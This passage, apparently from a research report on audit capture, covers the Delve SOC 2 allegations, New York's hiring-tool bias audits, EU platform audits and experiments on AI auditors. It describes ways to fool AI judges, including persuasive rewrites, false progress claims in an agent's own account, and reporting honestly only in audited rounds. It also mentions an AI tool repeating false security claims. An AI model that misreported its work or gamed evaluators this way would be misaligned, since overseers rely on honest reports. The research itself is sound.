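The contracts behind these referrals can give the vendor a lot of control. In April 2026 the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* described the contract terms that worry the AICPA's ethics staff. A vendor may sell the audit as part of a package and set the auditor's fee or reserve the right to change it. It may impose a deadline, sit in on the auditor's meetings with the client, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence. Some contracts require the vendor and the auditor to help each other keep the client, or forbid them to disparage each other.

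This is a stronger form of the fee dependence in Gujarat. A strict pollution auditor there risked losing one plant as a client, but an audit firm that gets most of its work from one platform could lose all the clients from that platform at once. The clients may not know about this pressure.

Low prices can also limit how much testing an auditor does. DeepDelver's employer paid Delve $6,000 for SOC 2, down from an opening offer of $15,000. The price included a second certification and a penetration test (a simulated attack). DeepDelver also claims that a director of one audit firm offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000. If so, the auditors could hardly have spent many hours on testing.

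### From collecting evidence to writing the conclusion

Accountants who criticise the vendors still like some of what the software does. It can pull evidence from a client's systems into a dashboard, so the client doesn't have to send dozens of screenshots. Platforms also supply policy texts, run automated tests, fill in security questionnaires from prospective customers and assemble draft reports. Most of this is automated compliance, which a company is free to buy.

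A SOC 2 report has four main parts, and the rules on who writes them show where a platform has to stop:

1. The auditor's report gives the overall opinion, and only the CPA may write it.
2. Management's assertion is the company's signed statement that the rest of its information is accurate.
3. The system description covers the company's products, infrastructure and safeguards. The company is responsible for it.
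4. The last part lists the controls, the tests and the results. The company chooses the controls, often with the platform's advice, but the auditor must design the tests and write the results.

A platform can therefore suggest controls, help with the description and gather raw evidence without judging any of it. It takes over the auditor's job when it writes the opinion or the test results. Even placeholder text is risky, because if a draft already contains the words "no exceptions noted", the auditor can pass the client by doing nothing. Reporting a problem means rewriting the draft and perhaps defending the change to a platform that supplies much of the audit firm's work.

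### The allegations

Both sides agree that the central documents came from Delve. In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that anyone could open a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote to customers that human error had exposed a document linking to draft reports, that the email's other claims were false, and that their audits were valid. DeepDelver, who worked for one of those customers and had exchanged information with people at others, published the files and an analysis of them in March.

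DeepDelver counted 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for ISO 27001, an international security standard. The most quoted finding is that 493 of the 494 reports contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. One shared sentence doesn't show that 99.8 percent of the reports were near-identical. Two other stock phrases, one of them ungrammatical, appeared in 492 and 493 files.

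DeepDelver's more damaging allegation is that all 259 Type II reports gave the same test results in the same words. Each recorded that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents", with the same word missing. Each also recorded that the company had made no significant changes to its staff's roles and had lost no customers during the period. One young company might go three months without any of these events, but it is unlikely that all 259 did.

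The second allegation is that Delve wrote the conclusions before the auditor could have had the evidence. Some drafts already included the auditor's opinion and test results but still had blanks where the customer was supposed to describe its business. Delve's staff also seem to have tested the system with dummy entries. In one row of the spreadsheet, nearly every field was the letter "g", and the matching draft had an auditor's report about a company called "g", which an auditor is unlikely to have had any part in.

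The drafts could still be templates that the auditor completes later. DeepDelver therefore compared drafts with the final reports some customers had published, and found that only the auditor's digital signature had changed. If that is true of most of the reports, the template defence fails. DeepDelver says it is, but shows the comparison for only a few companies.

The third allegation is that Delve supplied invented records. The platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings, three simulated security incidents and ten standard risks, which customers could accept with a click. DeepDelver also alleges that when employees had not completed their security tasks before the observation period began, Delve marked their training, background checks and laptop settings as complete and attached the same stock evidence for each person. This would go well beyond offering a template, but the allegation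 rests mainly on DeepDelver's own account.

The last allegation is that the audit firms only signed the reports. DeepDelver estimates that over 99 percent of Delve's customers in the previous six months used one of two firms, and describes both as Indian operations with little more than mailing addresses in the United States. Being based in India is not evidence of good or bad auditing, though it would contradict Delve's alleged promise of American auditors. A better clue is a draft report with one firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number beside the opinion. The audit firms' working papers would show directly whether anyone had tested the controls.

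DeepDelver is anonymous, plainly angry and sometimes too quick to draw conclusions, for example when linking an employee to the report generator because a test entry contained the person's first name. But DeepDelver published the files, so others can check the claims about shared wording.

### Delve's denial

Delve replied on 20 March, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve describes itself as an automation platform that does not issue reports. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final opinion, and that customers can bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network. Delve attributes the repeated wording to standard sets of controls and to report templates that the auditors supplied. It calls the board minutes and policies starting points that customers are responsible for correcting.

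Standard controls would explain much of the overlap, including the sentence found in 493 files, but not why hundreds of companies would have the same test results. Delve doesn't address that in its reply. Delve says customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. This order is harmless if the draft leaves the results blank, but DeepDelver alleges that they were already filled in.

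Soon afterwards, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and acknowledged that the company had fallen short of its own standards while growing quickly. Delve dropped some audit firms, offered free repeat audits to all active customers and stopped "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Kaushik did not admit to faking anything and blamed a cyberattacker who, he said, had bought the product under false pretences, taken the audit spreadsheet and used it for a smear campaign. Even if that is true, it has no bearing on whether the reports were honest.

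The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that by April Delve had disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. Some customers tried to distinguish their security from their compliance paperwork. Scape, for example, told its users in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be true, but outsiders need a reliable audit to check it.

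### The accounting profession's response

Accountants had described the problem before DeepDelver's post. In February, the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, quoted Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman on some high-volume competitors. He said that if you compare any five of their reports, "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo". He did not name the competitors. Schellman competes for the same clients, so he had a reason to disparage cheap reports, but DeepDelver later reported the same pattern.

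The ethics article of April 2026 applies the profession's existing code to contracts with vendors. The auditor must set the audit fee, and letting a vendor control it may destroy the auditor's independence. An auditor can't let a vendor advertise a "100% pass rate" on the auditor's behalf. If safeguards can't reduce a serious threat to independence, the auditor should turn down the work. The advice is sound, but it binds accountants and not software vendors, and an accountant who follows it may lose the work to one who doesn't.

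In May, the AICPA's Peer Review Board issued guidance on SOC 2 risks for peer reviewers, the outside accountants who check a sample of a firm's audits. According to the AICPA, the sample must include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that work is "nonconforming", meaning that it breaks professional standards in some important respect, if the firm's reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because it did not adapt them to each client. Under the guidance, reviewers should ask how the firm uses outside platforms and whether it finishes audits implausibly fast. If they see warning signs, they should compare several reports, often about five, from different partners.

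The board also acknowledged that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A template report can look good by itself, and its faults may appear only when it is compared with another client's report. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews early and help them choose which audits to examine. A firm that fails may have to change its quality procedures or have an outsider check its finished audits. Neither article mentions Delve or gives the number of firms that have failed on these grounds.

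The AICPA is revising SOC 2 and taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (isaacobannon, 2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification for AI systems and agents. Buyers may come to treat that certificate much as they treat a SOC 2 report.

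### Template fraud and capture

If the allegations are true, this was mostly ordinary fraud. A script copied a favourable verdict into every report, so nobody had to sway an AI auditor's judgment. DeepDelver found hardly any AI in the product. Kaushik disputes this, citing more than 600 automated tests.

DeepDelver used two AI features. One was a chatbot that gave advice on each task. More than half the time, it flagged the evidence on the platform as insufficient, yet the company passed its audit. The other feature answered security questionnaires from prospective customers. It completed about 70 percent of one questionnaire, partly by repeating claims in the company's stock policies, including a 200-hour penetration test that never took place. One user's experience is limited evidence, but it suggests that an AI system can apply a stricter standard than the people selling it and still repeat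 false records it cannot check.

The case would still count as capture in the sense used here, though the influence is spread over many firms. Customers wanted a quick pass, and the platform that sold it to them also chose most of their auditors. Many customers may have believed their audits were genuine, but DeepDelver's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and said nothing when the questionnaire tool gave false answers.

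Buyers made this easier by accepting symbolic compliance. DeepDelver recalls that quite a few large customers never opened the report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to send. By asking for these supporting documents, those buyers got further than the auditor allegedly did.

Buyers could not have spotted the template, however, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and a buyer rarely has a second supplier's report for comparison. The platform, the audit firms and the peer reviewers could see many reports, but no one compared hundreds of them in public until a spreadsheet leaked and an anonymous customer did so.

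Comparing reports will probably become less useful. The missing word revealed the template, but a language model could write 494 reports in different words, each with plausible details and no testing behind it. A peer reviewer would then have to repeat some of the tests, such as checking whether a sample of laptops has disk encryption. DeepDelver's company had a few unencrypted laptops, and Delve allegedly still approved the company under HIPAA, the American law on health data.

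## Legally required audits of algorithms: hiring tools in New York and large platforms in Europe

New York City requires audits of some hiring software, whereas no law required Delve's customers to buy an audit. The city's Local Law 144, which took full effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

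The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score or classify candidates, if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that the law applies to screening as well as the final choice. The law doesn't cover software that only searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. Employers must post a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city that they use such a tool.

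### The impact ratio

The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose the software advances 60 of 200 men who apply for a job, or 30 percent, and 39 of 150 women, or 26 percent. The impact ratio for women is 26 divided by 30, or 0.87.

American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can post the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

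Some tools score each candidate and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss large disparities, because a company that interviews only the top 5 percent may find hardly any women there even if equal shares of men and women score above the median.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. So two companies can use the same software but only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An earlier version of the rules would have covered most such tools, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). *Auditing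 the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found industry lobbying shaped the definition.

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

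These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old, so the rate may differ elsewhere and may have risen since.

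Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results. The fine is 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, up to about 547,500 dollars a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the person suing.

### The city agency's one finding in 32

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to catch employers that skip the audit, but it has relied on complaints, and applicants seldom know that software screened them. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

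AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* reports that the agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but when the comptroller's staff rechecked the same companies, they found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. These are possible violations, and one company could account for more than one, but the difference is too large to blame on a few borderline cases. The agency most needed to find employers that disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, but it struggled most with these employers, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

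The agency promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in mid-2025. The agency has since become more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money and staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's AI plan stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The agency is now better equipped to look for missing audits, but it is unclear whether it has penalised anyone for lacking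 one.

### What the posted audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53 percent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent. Employers therefore publish some unflattering results, though this can't show how many others they withhold.

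The ratios are also less certain than they look, because many applicants don't state their race or sex and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much the missing data could matter by assuming that everyone whose data was missing belonged to one group. In the example above, suppose another 30 applicants did not give their sex. If all were women and the software rejected every one, it would have advanced 39 of 180 women, and their ratio would be 0.72 instead of 0.87. If it advanced all 30, the ratio would be 1.28. Under the worst assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28 percent.

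Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow auditors to use test data when an employer has too few records, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which will give every group about the same result however biased the actual tool is.

JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers posted audits of tools made by the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues think these audits probably drew on the same analyses. The city lets auditors pool several employers' data, so the overlap has an innocent explanation, unlike the identical test results in the Delve files. But a reader can't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

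Software can easily divide one selection rate by another without error, but it has no more information than a human auditor about applicants missing from the file. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that their auditing company, Eticas, built for these calculations, and list data reliability among the problems they met.

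### Clients and their auditors

To count as independent in New York City, an auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor, have a financial interest in either company, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, so the employer or the vendor picks one and pays the fee.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 17 practitioners and experts about how the law worked and concluded that it had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside audits. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Interviewees also believed that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

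Auditors depended on clients and vendors for data, and the rules included little guidance on how to choose it. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows that gave excellent results, but insisted that the firm would never do so. Another auditor's client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because about half the national population is female. The city forbids inferred data of this kind.

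Most of these failures are not capture. An employer that never commissions an audit may be evading the law, but it has no audit verdict to influence. The city agency missed most of the possible violations, but the evidence points to weak methods rather than pressure from employers.

An auditor isn't captured just because it follows rules that require only a narrow audit. One that correctly calculates impact ratios using the median score resembles the social auditors at Rana Plaza, who were not assigned to inspect the building's structure. Industry lobbying may have helped narrow the law. If so, the industry influenced the people who wrote the rules, as Stigler described.

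The auditor would be captured if an employer gave it data from only the most favourable months, or hired it because it was willing to test random scores. The interviews show that a client could easily do either, but nobody has redone a sample of the audits from the original records, so how often this happens is unknown.

Withheld reports are a harder case. The auditors may be honest, yet the published audits are more favourable than the audits as a whole because firms choose which ones to release. The effect on a job applicant is the same as if the auditors had been captured. Changing who hires the auditor would not help. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator for a public archive. It would be safer still for auditors to submit the reports themselves, so that employers could not withhold bad ones.

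### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these companies, so a platform can't decide for itself that it is exempt, as an employer can under New York's law.

The audit is also much broader. It covers the company's duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and public health. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After anything less than a positive opinion, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. The company must publish the audit report within three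 months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information. The Commission also receives the report, and can investigate the company and fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The Act's independence rules go further than New York's. An audit firm may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months after it. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

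But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. The limit on other services applies only to related work, so a firm could presumably audit a platform's content moderation while selling the platform tax advice. Contracts for other services seem to have been enough to sway the operators of China's air-quality stations.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expected large, established accounting firms to define what an algorithmic audit is. They studied the Act and Britain's Online Safety Act alongside companies' responses to public consultations and the services that audit firms advertised. The law requires companies to assess their algorithms but leaves the methods largely open, and the large accounting firms already have standard procedures and networks of subcontractors. Terzis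 and colleagues feared that tight deadlines and standard checklists would crowd out the more searching methods that researchers had developed.

Edelman's legal endogeneity works in much the same way, with auditors in place of personnel managers. The argument predates the first audit reports, so it is a prediction. American grant auditors became more lenient when they lost business. A global accounting firm can afford to lose one platform as a client, which is an argument for using large firms, but it may be less willing to lose the consulting work that the same company could offer.

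The timing of a yearly audit gives companies another opportunity to mislead the auditor. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a fairness score over 12 rounds to an auditor who checks some of the rounds. The auditor flags a reported score only if it differs from the true score by more than chance would explain. For a reported score *p* based on *n* cases, that margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a score of 0.5, the margin is about 0.03 for 1,000 cases and about 0.10 for 100. A company that exaggerates its score by 0.05 can therefore avoid being flagged by reporting on fewer cases.

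A minimum sample size stops this trick, but it doesn't stop a company that knows which rounds the auditor will check from reporting honestly only in those. In the simulation, which assumed that the company knew the schedule in advance, that strategy defeated every auditing policy the researchers tried. A secret random schedule, like that of the Gujarat backchecks, would be much harder to exploit.

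A simulation can't show that platforms behave this way, and an auditor with access to a full year's records has more evidence than the auditor in the simulation did. To find out whether platforms do behave this way, someone would have to repeat part of an audit. The Act doesn't require this, but it lets approved researchers request platform data to study systemic risks, and some of them could use that data to test an auditor's conclusions.

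### Ethics staff and documents inside AI companies

Even an honest audit is of little use if the company doesn't act on it. Many technology companies now have "responsible AI" teams, guidelines, toolkits and review forms, partly in anticipation of laws like these. These measures may change products, or they may be only symbolic compliance.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown, the work had become more professional and routine, and more companies used the toolkits and guidelines. But staff often lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools did not fit the particular products they were building. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well and have some stake in it.

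The review can't show how often a formal role or document changed a product, because few of the studies could have measured it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why a review form hinders engineers, but a poor way to learn whether the software treats people better afterwards, especially when the interviewees do the reviews themselves.

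Kalev and colleagues addressed the same problem in research on workplace diversity by comparing employers' workforces before and after each measure. A similar study of AI companies would need records of when each team introduced a review, and measurements of the team's products before and after, such as error rates for different groups of users. Companies hold most of those records. New York's audits could have supplied some of the measurements for hiring software, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the newer reports appeared to reuse the previous year's data.

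## An AI auditor that relies on the audited parties' own reports

The evidence is probably the easiest of the five points at which a firm can influence a check. A firm needs a contract to change an auditor's fee, or access to the software to loosen the auditor's settings, and either change may leave a trace. But every audited firm hands over records as an ordinary part of the audit, and it can select and word them to suit itself. Employers in New York could choose which applicants' data the auditor received, and Chinese power plants could choose which boilers had sensors.

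Because AI auditors read documents quickly and cheaply, people may give them nothing else to check. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act, gives the model a single technical document for each AI system. Some compliance experts interviewed for the paper suggested that people might curate such material for an assessment from business records and interviews with the audited firm. A model could judge that document perfectly and still be wrong about the system if the document is inaccurate. Ghanem and Al-Bander call an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". Tamper-resistant logs would stop a firm from rewriting its records later, but not from filing a misleading report in the first place.

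### A supply chain with one planted defect

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured how much an AI auditor loses by reading reports instead of the documents behind them. The experiment simulated a six-step supply chain: raw material certification, manufacturing, quality inspection, freight, distributor intake, and retailer intake. One AI agent handled each step and filed a report on it.

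In half of the runs, Arslan planted one defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing required record. An auditor running on a different AI model then had to name the step where the defect entered.

A separate server for each company controlled what its agents could see. Agents never read one another's reports, so none could persuade another. In each report, an agent indicated whether it was raising an alarm, named the type of problem and the step it suspected, and gave a free-text explanation. For example, an agent at the retailer might notice that an inspection record was missing but wrongly suspect the raw-material certifier.

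Before collecting the data, Arslan had publicly preregistered a different hypothesis, which was that telling agents they shared responsibility would make them worse at raising alarms, and that this effect would grow as more companies shared the chain. The results did not support it for either of the two AI models that played the agents.

The findings about the auditor are therefore mostly exploratory. Arslan had planned only a descriptive comparison of two kinds of evidence, and had to change one of them. The auditor was supposed to read the messages that agents sent each other, but the agents sent none, so it read their external reports instead. Those reports included the agents' own conclusions, which caused much of the trouble.

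### What the auditor found

The table shows how often the auditor named the right step when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini. The auditor ran on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized Chinese model.

| What the auditor read | No agent had named the true source | At least one agent had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents' reports | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| The same reports without the suspected step | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| The raw documents | 60.3% | 76.7% |

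The first column covers 59.5 percent of the episodes in the comparison. With the reports, the auditor was right in 4.1 percent of these episodes. Picking one of the five possible steps at random would have been right 20 percent of the time, and always naming the most common one would have been right 31 percent of the time. The auditor did worse because it nearly always chose a step that some agent had already named, and in these episodes every such step was wrong.

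The agents often made the same mistake. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the raw-material certifier about 95 percent of the time, wherever the problem had started. An auditor that assumes six reports are independent will treat their agreement as strong evidence, even though it comes from one model's bias.

Raw documents differ from reports in many ways, so that comparison can't show what misled the auditor. Arslan then deleted only the clause in each report that named the suspected step. Accuracy rose by 41.2 percentage points where no agent had named the true source and fell by 14.7 points where at least one had. The auditor less often declined to name a step after the deletion, so the gain did not come from avoiding difficult cases.

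The deletion closed only part of the gap, because the auditor still did better with the raw documents than with the trimmed reports. But both versions of the reports contained the same observations, and the auditor used them better when the report didn't include an answer. This shows that adding material to a report can make an auditor less accurate.

### False alarms and silence

In a separate test, Arslan told the auditor that there might be no defect. The auditor accused nobody in the 7,996 defect-free episodes where every agent stayed silent. But when a GPT-4.1 Mini agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4 percent of episodes. Arslan concludes that the auditor mostly relays allegations and does little checking itself.

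The false alarms support that conclusion better than the silence does. No agent in the silent episodes deserved an accusation, so an excellent auditor would also have accused none. Capture would more often involve a real defect that every agent leaves out of its report, so a fair test would count how often the auditor finds such defects.

### Stronger auditors and a second industry

The main result also holds with stronger auditors. Arslan repeated the deletion with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on about 200 episodes of each kind. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and none had named the true source, GPT-5 found it in 5.0 percent of episodes with the full reports and 28.1 percent after the suspected step was deleted. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 13.5 to 52.5 percent. GPT-5 recovered less than the cheaper Qwen model had, so a more capable auditor is not necessarily more independent.

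Deleting the suspected step also helped both auditors when the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. But Claude Sonnet 5 had already found 46 percent of the sources with the full reports, so a better model may resist some wrong suggestions.

Arslan also built a software delivery chain in which different vendors handled steps such as building, testing and security scanning. With GPT-4.1 Mini agents, the deletion raised accuracy from 6.8 to 54.5 percent in cases where no agent had named the true source. In this chain, the deletion did not detectably lower accuracy when an agent had named the source, probably because the rest of the report contained enough information to find it.

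Arslan fixed the protocols for the stronger auditors and the software chain before collecting the data, which makes the finding more reliable than a single exploratory result. But both environments are simulations, and the planted defects were fairly simple.

### When to remove the audited parties' conclusions

Removing conclusions is not always an improvement, because some of them are right. Arslan expresses the trade-off as a weighted average:

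Change in accuracy = (share of cases where the parties are wrong × change in those cases) + (share where they are right × change in those cases)

Suppose a regulator's AI auditor reads reports from suppliers. In trials, deleting the suppliers' conclusions raises the auditor's accuracy by 40 points in cases where the conclusions are wrong and lowers it by 10 points where they are right. If the conclusions are wrong in 30 percent of cases, deleting them raises overall accuracy by 5 points (0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 10). If they are wrong in only 10 percent, deleting them lowers it by 5 points (0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 10). The regulator should delete the conclusions if they are wrong more than 20 percent of the time.

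With Arslan's figures for GPT-4.1 Mini, the break-even point is about 26 percent, and the agents were wrong far more often than that. The formula then predicts a gain of almost 19 points, but the overall accuracy Arslan reports rose by only 9.5 points, from 26.0 to 35.5 percent. The reported accuracy presumably covers a different set of episodes.

The formula also counts every mistake equally. A regulator that cares much more about missing a dangerous defect than about blaming the wrong supplier for a late form would need to weight the cases. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an operator can withhold the conclusions from the auditor. The auditor could also reach its own verdict before reading the conclusions, which would preserve some of their value and make any change to its verdict visible.

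### Honest mistakes and self-interest

Arslan's agents were mistaken, but they had no stake in the verdict, since no company paid them and none stood to lose a customer. The experiment therefore shows that the conclusions of audited parties can sway an AI auditor, but not that firms can capture one.

The agents were worse at identifying faults at their own companies because of their position in the chain, not because they were protecting those companies. With six companies in the chain, GPT-4.1 Mini agents identified the source correctly 6.1 percent of the time when their own company was at fault and 37.2 percent of the time when another was. An agent at the faulty step receives documents that already contain the defect, so it blames an earlier step. Arslan found similar patterns when one company ran the whole chain and there was no other company to blame.

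A self-interested firm would be harder to handle than these agents. Arslan proposes that an operator use trial cases with known answers to estimate how often the audited parties are wrong, as long as later cases resemble the trials. A firm that recognised the trials could report honestly in them and mislead the auditor later. It could also distort its observations, not only its conclusions, so deleting one clause would achieve much less.

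### Writing to win over an AI judge

Other experiments come closer to self-interested reporting because someone writes the submission to get a better verdict. Most test AI systems that review scientific papers or grade answers. These tasks resemble an audit in that the judge compares a document with a standard.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that changing a paper's presentation, while keeping its methods and results the same, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. The reviewers often believed a paper had dealt with a weakness when it only appeared to. Judges in Edelman's research made much the same mistake when they accepted a grievance procedure as proof of fair treatment, so an AI auditor could be just as receptive to symbolic compliance.

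A single automated rewrite can raise the score an AI reviewer gives a paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 0.45 points from one rewrite. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial automated edits raised the overall score of 36 percent of papers. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would respond to the same edits, so these results don't establish that people are harder to impress.

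The effect also appears when the right answer isn't a matter of taste. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive wording raised AI judges' scores for incorrect mathematics by up to 8 percent. The 14 judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and even the most resistant gave somewhat higher scores.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) is the closest parallel to Arslan's experiment. It gave AI judges screenshots, a list of an agent's actions and the agent's own account of its reasoning, and asked them whether the agent had completed a task on the web. When the researchers rewrote only the account, the judges passed many more failed tasks. False claims of progress misled them more than a confident style did. Warning the judges not to trust the account reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and stricter judges often rejected more tasks that had succeeded.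 The judges were misled even though they had the screenshots, so giving an AI auditor independent evidence may not be enough if it also reads the firm's version of events.

An experiment with real corporate documents is more reassuring in one respect. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to score European companies' disclosures about their emissions targets. They then had an AI rewrite the disclosures of 100 companies not on a recognised list of climate leaders to make them sound greener. When the AI was told to keep the facts and length the same, the average score rose only from 2.96 to 3.20 out of 5. But most scores were close together, so even this small rise cut the measured gap between these companies and the leaders by about a third.

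When the AI was free to invent achievements, the gap almost disappeared. Chuang and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect the judge to catch these inventions, because it sees only the disclosure. A company officer has to sign the real documents, which gives some protection that the judge can't.

### Companies that know a machine is reading

Companies already adjust their filings for machine readers. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied American companies' financial filings and estimated machine readership partly from automated downloads. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used less of the language that algorithms score as negative. The paper uses the publication of a financial word list in 2011 and the release of the language model BERT in 2018 as evidence that machine readership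 caused the change, since each gave companies a clearer idea of what algorithms would penalise.

This is better evidence of motive than any of the laboratory studies, though the readers were investors rather than auditors, and a change of tone doesn't prove that anyone was misled. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft filings so that AI models will miss or play down unwelcome information. But it names no such company, and its main example is a university class exercise.

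Companies may also respond by disclosing less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* predicts from a theoretical model that firms will withhold more when AI processes what they publish. AI systems sometimes make up information, and in the model these errors make it easier for a firm to stay silent. This matters less for an auditor that can demand records than for an investor, who has to rely on what the company discloses.

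### A firm that plans around the audit

A firm that reports repeatedly can influence the evidence without inventing anything, by choosing when to report, how to define its results and whom to include. Burnat and Davidson model all three choices in the 12-round simulation in which a company escaped detection by learning the audit schedule.

The model makes several strong assumptions. The auditor commits to its policy first, and the firm sees that policy and adapts its strategy to it in advance. The true fairness score, between 0 and 1, drifts up or down a little each round. Whenever the auditor checks a round, it learns the true score exactly. Nobody punishes the firm or corrects its figures, and the firm doesn't change its strategy in response to events, even after the auditor catches it.

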